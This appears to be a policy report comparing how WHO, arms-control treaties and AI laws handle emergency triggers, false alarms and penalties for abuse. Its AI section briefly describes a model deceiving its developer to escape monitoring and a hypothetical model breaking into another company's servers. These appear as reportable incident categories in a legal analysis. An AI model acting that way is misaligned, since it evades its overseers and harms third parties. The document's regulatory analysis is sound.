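The 2022 mpox emergency ended in May 2023, and Tedros declared a second one in August 2024. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an October 2026 report, the Independent Panel argues that both followed long neglect of a disease known for decades in Central and West Africa. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, quotes Els Torreele, who wrote the report, as saying that in 2023 "a lot of alarm bells were ringing". Cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through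 sexual contact. Wealthy countries had vaccinated people at risk after the first declaration, but the DRC, the centre of the epidemic, had no vaccines. The panel recommends earlier investment in local health care and research rather than another level of alert.

The second mpox emergency ended on 5 September 2025, on the committee's advice. A day earlier the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, had decided that mpox remained an emergency for the continent. The two groups of experts reached different conclusions partly because they were assessing the disease for different populations.

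The first test of the new rules came in May 2026, when the Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, spread in Ituri, a province in the east of the DRC. Two infected travellers turned up in Uganda's capital on 15 and 16 May. Tedros consulted the two governments and declared a PHEIC on 17 May, before convening the committee. He also determined that the event was not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out the reasons for the PHEIC under each criterion:

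- **Extraordinary.** The DRC had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment.
- **International spread.** Uganda had confirmed two cases in people who had travelled from the DRC.
- **Coordinated response.** The two countries needed help to establish the extent of the outbreak and to control it.

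Uncertainty was a reason to declare an emergency, as it had been for the Zika virus in 2016, but in January 2020 some members had preferred to wait.

Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, as WHO (2026) acknowledged. He relied on the paragraph of Article 12 under which the committee advises only on recommendations when the affected countries agree with the determination. Another paragraph lists the committee's advice among the matters the Director-General "shall consider" in making a determination, so the two paragraphs fit together awkwardly. According to EMJ's *79th WHA*, Tedros told WHO's member states that he had not acted "lightly".

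The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points. Its agreement is weaker evidence than advice given beforehand, because rejecting an announced emergency would have embarrassed WHO and confused the response. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the chair, Lucille Blumberg, as saying that the prime aim was "to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC. Not waiting for the committee saved about two days, but WHO's staff thought the outbreak had begun a couple of months earlier. The standard test had missed it because it was designed for a different Ebola virus. The faster route also requires the affected governments' agreement, so it would not help against a government that denies an outbreak.

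The declaration was justified. By 23 August the outbreak had caused 5,584 confirmed cases and 2,680 deaths, according to WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). More people had already died than in the whole 2018–20 outbreak, so a prompt alarm had not been enough to contain the disease.

The fear of travel bans also proved realistic. In its declaration, WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, and WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the formal recommendations did not support suspending flights or refusing entry. Anderson reports that by 20 May the United States had nevertheless barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan. In the same week its Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, criticised WHO for identifying the outbreak "a little late". The ban may have been a response to the outbreak itself, and if so, delaying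 the declaration would not have prevented the ban.

The committee met again on 18 August, four days before the first recommendations were due to expire. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Tedros again followed the committee's advice that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. WHO updated the recommendations in November after another meeting.

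### Published reasons as a safeguard

Detailed reasons make political influence on a Director-General easier to detect, though they don't prevent it. Anyone can compare the evidence of May 2026 with that of June 2019 and ask why WHO reached a different answer. Detailed reasons also expose factual errors. The May statement at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. When a further test was negative, WHO corrected the text the same day and published both the old and new wording. In 2009, it had made edits without announcing them.

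In its 2026 declaration, WHO gave its evidence for a PHEIC under each criterion but did not say which conditions for a pandemic emergency were missing. A later Director-General under pressure to declare a pandemic emergency, or not to, will have no precedent to point to. Refusals need explaining as much as declarations do, because missing a real emergency can do more harm than raising a false alarm.

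The gap is larger when no committee meets. The Director-General decides whether to convene one, and a decision not to leaves researchers no statement to study. No Emergency Committee met on mpox between May 2023 and August 2024, while cases were rising in the DRC. WHO could close this gap by publishing a short explanation whenever it decides against convening a committee, though affected governments might then be less willing to share early information in confidence.

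## Can evidence rules, voting filters and penalties deter misuse?

Having to publish reasons may restrain an official who needs to look impartial, but it does little to stop a government that wants a platform for an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty go further, with anti-abuse clauses that let the parties reject a bad-faith request to inspect another state's territory, or penalise the state that made it. The chemical treaty has been in force since 1997, but no party has ever requested one of its short-notice "challenge" inspections. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first, so its clause has never applied to anyone.

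The lessons from inspections carry over to emergency meetings because the parties face much the same choice. A state makes an accusation, the accused denies it, and other governments must decide within days whether to spend time and money on it. The accuser may gain from the process whatever the outcome. But a false accuser risks less by calling a meeting, because a meeting can end without any finding, while inspectors may find evidence that clears the accused. Inspections can also expose military and commercial secrets, which justifies a stricter filter for inspections than for meetings.

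### Who has to win the vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention and three-quarters of all its members vote to stop it. That requires 31 of the 41 members, so those who abstain or stay away help the state that requested the inspection. The requesting state and the accused state can't vote, which has the same effect if they sit on the Council.

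*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary case. The experts thought the Council was extremely unlikely to vote to block an inspection. They also noted that many Council members' representatives were based in Brussels, not at the organisation's headquarters in The Hague, and might not arrive within the 12 hours allowed, in which case the inspection would go ahead.

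Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs 30 of the Council's 51 votes, so 22 members can block it by withholding their support. If the requesting and accused states are both members, neither can vote, so 20 others are enough.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer another state's question | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Evidence for an inspection request | "All appropriate information" | Monitoring data or other technical information |
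| If the Council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Time limit for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Penalties named for abuse | Some or all of the inspection's cost | Preparation costs, loss of the right to request inspections, loss of the right to a Council seat |

The difference matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. If 40% of a council supports a request, 20% opposes it and 40% abstains, the request succeeds under the chemical rule and fails under the test-ban rule. Judging by the positions governments published on Russia's accusation in 2022, the chemical rule would have allowed that meeting and the test-ban rule would have prevented it.

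Neither rule separates true accusations from false ones. Like the Security Council's procedural vote, both depend on how many governments are willing to support or offend the states involved. The chemical rule is the better model for meetings. A needless meeting usually does much less harm than a missed emergency, so it makes sense to block only requests that nearly everyone considers abusive.

If the council has to assemble to vote on whether to hold a meeting, the caller already has an audience of several dozen governments, which may be most of what a false accuser wanted. Members could avoid this by voting in writing, but they would then have less chance to question the caller.

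The test-ban treaty also limits harassment without requiring anyone to prove bad faith. No state has to accept two inspections at the same time. The Council receives a progress report within 25 days of approving an inspection, and a majority of all its members can then end the inspection. A treaty on emergency meetings could similarly bar a second meeting on an accusation while the first is still open.

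### What the caller must do first

Both treaties say that states "should, whenever possible" first try to settle their doubts by consulting one another. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, so a state can request an inspection without consulting first.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can question another government directly or through the Executive Council. If the answer is inadequate, the state can ask again, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the available information. If the state is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. If the matter is urgent or remains unresolved after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all the parties, which needs the support of one-third of them.

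The test-ban treaty has similar steps but shorter deadlines. If a state sends a question through the Council, the Council must forward it within 24 hours, the accused state must answer within 48 hours, and the Council must pass on the answer within another 24. Under *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a special session of all the parties needs majority support, a much higher threshold than in the chemical treaty.

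Compulsory consultation would resolve some misunderstandings before they reached a council, but it would also warn violators, who could then hide the evidence. The experts at Tucker's workshop thought many governments would take an inspection request without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", but they also recognised that asking first could give the accused time to clean up the site.

*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes how the treaty's negotiators argued over the same point. Some wanted consultation to come first as a rule. Others objected that the traces of a nuclear test fade, so any delay could ruin an inspection. Under the compromise, the state calling for an inspection must report the results of its consultations or explain why it did not consult. While the Council considers the request, the head of the secretariat also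 asks the accused state for an explanation, due within 72 hours.

Running the two processes in parallel adds little time, and emergency meetings could use the same method. But consultation does little to deter a caller acting in bad faith, who can ask questions, reject the answers and proceed, as Russia did in 2022.

### What counts as evidence

The chemical treaty requires a caller to provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern and not to make unfounded requests. The head of the secretariat checks that the request contains the required details, such as the site and the suspected violation. According to Tucker, the treaty sets no particular standard of proof, and the caller does not have to reveal its sources.

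In the workshop's imaginary case, a conversation, an intercepted telephone call and infrared images were enough for the United States to request an inspection of a chemical plant under the chemical treaty. In the conversation, a worker told an American paediatrician that the plant was making "gas warfare agents", but she did not know his name. The call was about missing ingredients, and the images showed unusual activity at night.

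A request under the test-ban treaty must rest on data from the treaty's International Monitoring System, on technical information a state has gathered itself, for example by satellite, or on both. An informant's story alone would not be enough. The monitoring system uses sensors to pick up signs of explosions in the ground, sea and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases.

A rule that requires records from independent stations is harder for a false accuser to satisfy than one that simply asks for more evidence. A government can't easily make independent stations record an explosion that did not happen, but it can produce hundreds of pages of documents to support almost any charge, and small delegations may lack the staff to check them.

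The rule works because nuclear explosions leave physical signals and the parties have built a network to detect them. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a country would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to be 90% sure of evading the seismic network. No comparable network can detect the contents of a laboratory or a chemical plant. If the biological or chemical treaty required such data, many well-founded requests would fail along with the false ones.

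Even for nuclear tests, the academy conceded, the Council might demand so much evidence that it never approves an inspection. By the earlier calculation, if a missed emergency does 20 times as much harm as a needless meeting, an evidence requirement is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 20 needless meetings for each real emergency it keeps off the agenda.

Neutral evidence can also help a caller when the rules don't require it. In 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia after the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the chemical treaty, confirmed that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. When Germany asked in 2023 whether Russia had used riot control agents as a weapon in Ukraine, the OPCW had drawn no conclusion about reports of such use, and only six states joined Germany. Chalmers and Wingo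 suggest that the OPCW's finding explains the wider support in the first case. Two cases can't establish this, especially as the questions differed. The 45 states asked Russia what it was doing about the poisoning, while Germany's group asked directly whether Russia had broken the treaty.

### What happens to an abusive caller

After a challenge inspection, the chemical treaty's Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accused broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope and whether the caller abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the caller should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection, but it doesn't have to charge the caller anything.

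The test-ban treaty is more specific. Some online copies omit the first penalty in paragraph 67 of Article IV, but the full text appears in a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to take measures such as these:

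- (a) requiring the caller to pay for any preparations the secretariat has made
- (b) suspending the caller's right to request inspections for a period
- (c) suspending its right to serve on the Council for a period

Each treaty omits a case that the other covers. The chemical treaty mentions payment only in its rules on the review after an inspection, so a caller whose request the Council blocks in the first 12 hours faces no stated charge. Paragraph 67 of the other treaty covers blocked and interrupted inspections but not completed ones. If a completed inspection is found to have been abusive, the Council has to rely on that treaty's general article on sanctions.

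A rejected request is also not automatically abusive. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 Council members can defeat a request by withholding their votes, but the Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members, or 34, to decide a matter of substance. A caller would therefore probably escape a finding of abuse if 18 members were unwilling to condemn it. In the chemical treaty's Council, where the same majority is 28 of 41, 14 would be enough. The two-thirds rule protects unpopular states that call in good faith, but also abusive callers with enough allies.

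### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

If the anti-abuse clause had deterred only false requests, states should still have made some sincere ones. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the chemical treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. No state requested one in Syria either, where investigators repeatedly found that chemical weapons had been used.

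The right to inspect may have deterred some violations, as its designers hoped, but it did not deter Syria's. Deterrence of false requests is also a weak explanation, because the only named penalty is a share of the costs, which the Council may choose not to charge. A large military power could easily afford it.

The Syrian case provides better evidence about the voting filter. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, the Executive Council told the OPCW to inspect any site that a party identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought an inspection unwarranted or consultation had resolved the matter. The Council had no power to stop such an inspection. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that no party used this right either. Since removing the Council's vote did not lead to a request, fear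 of losing that vote was probably not the main obstacle.

Callers had more reason to fear an inconclusive result. The accused may have 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them into the site, and a challenge inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the accused agrees to extend it. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but not personal cars. The workshop experts thought inspectors might find suspicious discrepancies but were unlikely to find a "smoking gun". A violator could then present the lack of proof as evidence of innocence.

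A laboratory at Barzah, near Damascus, illustrates the risk. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes inspections there that the OPCW's Executive Council ordered in 2016. The OPCW notified Syria on 19 January 2017 of an inspection ten days later. Syria postponed it, citing security, and inspectors did not get in until late February. They did not inspect every area. On a second visit that November, inspectors found no banned activity. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France destroyed the laboratory with missiles.

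Greengarden argues that the allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead. It would have given Syria less warning than the earlier visits and might have shown whether the allies' intelligence was right. But if another team had found nothing, any later military action would have been harder to justify. Trapp, who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, says governments also feared that the inspection procedure would be damaged if its first use failed.

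Retaliation is another plausible concern, because a state that requests an inspection may have to accept one in return. Tucker lists this among the political considerations, along with the need to protect intelligence sources. Russia's later conduct makes the fear look realistic. When the 45 states questioned it about Navalny, Russia sent the governments involved its own questions, on matters such as the treatment he received in Germany. It did the same to Germany in 2023.

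Governments also had alternatives that took less effort or were easier to control. Britain told the other parties in 2003 that it had settled some of its doubts about other states in private talks. Some governments had corrected their declarations, and others had invited British officials to visit a site. For Syria, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's consent. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, which did not require the Council's agreement.

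These alternatives also had drawbacks. Private talks leave no public record, and sanctions do not establish facts. The missions in Syria depended on consent and had no terms of reference agreed by the parties, which made it easier for critics to accuse the missions of bias.

The alternatives and the fear of an inconclusive result together explain the lack of requests better than the anti-abuse clause does. But most of this evidence comes from specialists' accounts, and governments seldom explain publicly why they did not use a procedure.

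Disuse has probably become one reason challenge inspections remain unused. The workshop experts thought one or two a year would be healthy. After five years without any, they no longer considered such inspections a normal part of the treaty. A first request now would be even more political. Parties to a new agreement could avoid this by using its emergency procedure early for minor questions. Otherwise, even a sincere request may look hostile.

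### Misuse of the steps without penalties

The penalties named in both treaties apply to inspection requests, not to requests for clarification or for a special session to discuss the answers. Chalmers and Wingo point out that the test-ban treaty's rule on frivolous requests does not cover the clarification stage. That treaty's Council has a general power to consider "abuse of the rights established by this Treaty", but the treaty sets no specific penalty for an abusive request for clarification.

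The exchanges over Navalny and Ukraine took place at this unprotected stage. Chalmers and Wingo found that Russia's questions often had no obvious link to doubts about the other states' compliance with the treaty. France, Germany, Sweden and Britain answered them anyway. By May 2024 neither dispute was close to a solution, and Russia and Germany had both taken their requests about Ukraine to the Executive Council.

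Chalmers and Wingo acknowledge that Russia's concerns may be sincere. Any penalty for excessive questions would also fall on states that ask many because earlier answers were evasive. A limit on length, or a requirement to say which treaty obligation each question concerns, would be easier to apply than a test of good faith. Either rule would force callers to be precise and reduce the burden on small delegations.

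### When can others believe an alarm?

Legislatures face a similar problem when they rely on complaints to learn what government agencies are doing. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this system to a fire alarm. In *Learning from Oversight* (1994), Arthur Lupia and McCubbins asked when a legislator who can't observe an agency directly can learn something from the alarm. They identified three conditions that can make it informative:

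- **Shared interests.** The person raising the alarm wants much the same outcome as the legislator and so has little reason to mislead.
- **A penalty for lying.** Someone whose interests differ may still tell the truth if a lie would cost more than it gained.
- **A costly action.** If someone pays to act, others can infer that the result is worth at least that much to them.

Evidence rules, voting filters and penalties can each help deter misuse, though none is always necessary. An accusation from a friend of the accused is convincing because the friend has a reason to stay silent. This is one argument for asking callers to find a co-sponsor outside their own bloc, although an isolated state may be unable to find one even when its accusation is right.

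The third condition is the least reliable guide in diplomacy. A government that pays to call a meeting shows that it values the meeting, but it may want a platform more than it wants to establish the facts. A high price can therefore deter sincere callers before it deters false ones.

The second condition is harder to meet in a treaty than in a legislature. Legislators can set rules for the agencies and groups that inform them, but the states that might be punished under a treaty help write its rules and often help decide whether someone has broken them.

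### How large should a penalty be?

A hypothetical example shows how the size of a penalty interacts with the chance of imposing it correctly. Suppose that filing a request costs any state 1 and that a meeting is worth 5 to a false accuser. If the parties find abuse in 60% of such cases and impose a fine F, the accuser's expected gain is

**5 − 1 − 0.6 × F**

This is negative when F is above 4/0.6, or about 6.7, so a fine only slightly larger than the accuser's gain is enough to deter it.

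If the parties need consensus to find abuse, the accuser can block the finding. The chance of a fine then falls from 60% to zero, and the accuser gains 4 however large the fine is. The Biological Weapons Convention would have this problem if its members added a fine but kept their consensus rule.

Now consider a sincere state, to which the meeting is worth 2.5. Suppose there is a 5% risk that the parties will wrongly find its request abusive. Its expected gain is

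**2.5 − 1 − 0.05 × F**

| Fine | False accuser's expected gain | Sincere state's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | −2 | 1 |
| 30 | −14 | 0 |
| 40 | −20 | −0.5 |

With a fine of 40, the sincere state also stays silent, because it would expect to lose 2 in wrongful fines and 1 in filing costs to get a meeting worth 2.5. The other parties may lose much more from its silence, because the warning would have helped them too. Only fines between about 6.7 and 30 deter the false accuser without silencing the sincere state.

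This range disappears if the parties are bad at recognising abuse. Suppose they detect only 10% of false calls and punish 5% of sincere callers. The fine must then exceed 40 to deter the false accuser, but a fine of 30 is enough to stop the sincere state from calling, so no fine deters only the false accuser. With these values, the parties must be more than about 2.7 times as likely to punish a false accuser as a sincere one, which they can achieve through better investigation but not through larger fines.

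The fine needed to deter a false accusation also depends on what the accuser stands to gain. A government that wants to justify a war may value a platform at 50 rather than 5. Even with a 60% chance of a finding, the fine would then have to exceed about 82, far more than the sincere state could risk. Such penalties are therefore more likely to discourage opportunistic accusations than those a government considers vital.

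Paragraph 67(a) of the test-ban treaty bases the payment on what the secretariat has spent, which need not be related to what the accuser gains. If the Council rejected a request within 96 hours, the secretariat might have spent little. In the example, a bill of 2 would leave the false accuser with an expected gain of 2.8.

A higher filing fee would do worse. A fee of 3 would deter the sincere state, whose meeting is worth only 2.5, but would still leave the false accuser with a gain of 2. The fee would have to be at least 5 to stop the false accuser without other measures.

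### Who can afford to call a meeting?

Making the caller pay some or all of the costs of a request also favours rich states over poor ones. The OPCW divides its costs among its members using an adjusted version of the UN scale, which ranges from 0.001% for the poorest and smallest states to 22% for the largest contributor. If members shared its annual budget of €83 million strictly on the UN scale, a state at the bottom would owe €830 and the largest contributor about €18 million. A hypothetical €500,000 bill for an unsuccessful request would equal about 600 years of dues for the state at the bottom and ten days for the largest contributor.

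Charging for every request would be the most unfair option, because a poor state would pay even when its warning was justified. It would also discourage the states most likely to need outside help. Charging only after a finding of abuse is fairer, but a mistaken finding would still hurt a poor state more than a rich one.

#### Fines scaled to wealth

The parties could set fines as a share of each state's dues. A fine of 5% of a year's dues would be about €900,000 for the state with the highest dues and €42 for the state with the lowest. This would fix the unfairness, but a €42 fine would deter nobody, because a false accusation doesn't lose political value when the accuser has a small economy. A rich state could also ask a poor ally to file the request, then pay the ally's small fine.

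A minimum fine would keep the charge from becoming trivial, though it would be somewhat unfair to the poorest states. Charging every co-sponsor according to its means would discourage rich states from signing abusive requests, but it would not penalize a state that backed a request without signing it. It might also make governments reluctant to co-sign requests made in good faith.

Fines are useful only if states pay them. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. The organisation might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. A body that can't collect ordinary contributions from its largest member is unlikely to collect a fine from it. The shortage also makes challenge inspections harder.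 In 2002 the OPCW had no separate budget for them and would have had to cut routine inspections to pay for one.

#### Refundable deposits

A deposit solves the problem of collecting a fine, because the caller pays before the meeting and gets the money back unless the parties find abuse. In the example, a deposit of 10 has the same effect as a fine of 10. The false accuser expects to lose 2, while the sincere state still expects to gain 1.

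The refund rule matters as much as the size of the deposit. If callers got their deposits back only after proving their accusations, a sincere state would lose its money whenever the evidence was inconclusive. With a 50% chance of that, it would expect to lose 5 from the deposit alone and would stay silent. Cuba would have lost a deposit under such a rule in 1997, although nobody showed that it had acted in bad faith. The parties should therefore return deposits by default and keep them only after a finding of abuse.

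Poor states would still have to find the cash for a deposit at short notice. A common fund could lend it to them, but someone would have to decide which requests to support, which would add another filter. Scaling deposits to wealth would avoid that decision but bring back the problem of trivial amounts and proxies.

#### Loss of rights

A state's rights can be suspended even if it can't or won't pay a financial penalty. The test-ban treaty already suspends the vote of any state that owes at least two full years' contributions, unless the other parties accept that the state could not pay.

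Penalties also affect rich and poor states unevenly, but in a different direction. The test-ban treaty's criteria for choosing Council members include monitoring expertise and budget contributions, so large states can expect to serve often. They would lose more from a ban on serving than a small state that waits many years for its turn. Suspending the right to request inspections would matter more to a state with dangerous neighbours and few other ways to get information.

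The chemical treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the treaty, not for calling an abusive inspection. Syria had failed to complete the declaration of its chemical weapons. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that members restored its vote in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen in December 2024. Members could impose this penalty even on a state with a powerful ally, because that ally has no veto in the OPCW. But Syria did not resolve the dispute while Assad was in power, so there is little sign that the suspension changed his government's behaviour.

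States can also lose influence without a formal finding. In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. Chalmers and Wingo note that Russia kept its right to request clarification and could still take part in a special session on its own concerns.

Of the three penalties, temporary loss of the right to call meetings fits the offence most closely and requires no payment. Its main drawback is that a suspended state may later have a real emergency to report. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping suspensions short and by letting a suspended state call a meeting if another party in good standing signed the request. If the suspended state instead took its accusation to the press or another international body, the parties would still have to give the accused a way to answer.

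## What do AI incidents show about evasion and false alarms?

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties set rules for a state to bring an accusation to a council. But no international agreement on AI in force in early December 2026 appears to let a party call an emergency meeting, so nobody has yet had the chance to misuse or evade such a trigger. The evidence has to come from draft treaties and from domestic incident-reporting rules, which several events tested in 2026.

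### Treaties and drafts

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains the closest thing to a convening trigger. Article 23 requires the organisation's Secretary General to convene the parties "whenever necessary", and in any case when a majority of them or the Committee of Ministers asks. The article specifies no triggering event or deadline, and the convention has no anti-abuse clause. The convention is also not in force, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but in October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed no other ratification among the 21 signatories.

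*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments by American companies, so it does not fill the gap.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, or individual calculations. Inspectors would have to approve runs above 10^22. A party with a concern about another could demand an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If still dissatisfied, it could request a challenge inspection or turn to an Executive Council, which would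 at first consist of the United States and China.

The draft's articles on governance, disputes and inspections include no right to call an emergency meeting of the parties and no penalty for a bad-faith request. They would limit harassment by capping the challenge inspections a party must accept at 20 a year.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the chemical treaty, which go ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop them. Their draft instead requires the Council's consensus for an inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The veto would block inspections based on true accusations against the two leading AI powers as well as false ones.

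The draft partly compensates by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and by protecting whistleblowers. It also allows a party with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes. The Council would review these afterwards and could act against a party whose actions were excessive. This review is the closest the draft comes to an anti-abuse clause, but the consensus rule would presumably let a Council member block a finding against itself.

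Scher and colleagues guard more carefully against splitting, which Russia used to keep military exercises below the Vienna Document's limits. Their draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections or work on the same task, and it bars governments from breaking up a cluster to avoid monitoring. Only clusters no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips can stay unmonitored. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

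### What companies have to report

Under domestic rules, the reporting party is usually a company. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

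| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Deadline for a first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

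The code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of fundamental rights.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury
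- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

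These differences can matter more than the deadlines. Suppose a model breaks into another company's servers and copies its files, but nobody is hurt. If the damage is bad enough, the European code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it.

### How a company's choices affect the result

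The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look for problems has less to report. Health ministries have a similar freedom not to look when they decide whether to trace a patient's contacts. AI companies have more of this freedom because they also design the tests that show whether a model is dangerous.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes published frameworks in which developers list the dangerous capabilities they will look for, explain how and when they will test for them, and connect the results to decisions about development and release. SB 53 and the European code both require such frameworks but leave much of the content to developers.

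A company that never tests for a capability will not find it. And if a company tests a model only just before release, its own staff may have been using the model for months before anyone knows that it has crossed a threshold.

Even after a well-designed test, someone has to classify the result. In one test the Forum describes, novices try to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to +27. A company could truthfully report either that it found no significant effect or that it can't rule out a 27-point increase, which would more than double the success rate.

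The second reading is the relevant one if the company argues that its model is safe enough to release. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can't supply that limit, and the company has to rely more on its own judgement.

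Companies sometimes classify their own models as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful capabilities in that area. This shows that self-classification can work against a company's immediate commercial interest. It doesn't show how often companies have avoided such a classification, because they make no announcement when a model stays below the threshold.

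Outside auditors could narrow this discretion. The companies behind the White House Accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason not to be too strict.

### Why a fixed amount of computing power stops working

A threshold based on computing power avoids some of these problems, because the number of operations is easier to measure than danger. But such a threshold may now cover little. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world at the time.

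SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If a Claude model below that threshold caused an incident that met the rest of California's definition, Anthropic would not have to report it under SB 53. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, so it covers more models.

The cause is progress in training methods, which Kaplan says has contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By the third year it would also fall below the European threshold, though it would be just as dangerous.

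None of this shows that Anthropic evaded the law. Computing power is expensive, so companies have good reason to use less of it even without a threshold. Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, which doesn't suggest a plan to keep its models small.

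To find evasion, the clustering test for troop declarations would look for an excess of models just below 10^26 operations, but a model described only as using "fewer than 10^26" could have used 2 × 10^25 or 9.9 × 10^25. One company also releases too few models for a reliable test, and outsiders don't have the exact figures, so they have to estimate them from chips, time and efficiency. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 for Claude Mythos, assuming the equivalent of about 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of full speed. Kaplan wrote that public estimates have typically been too high, though Mythos may be one of the exceptions above 10^26.

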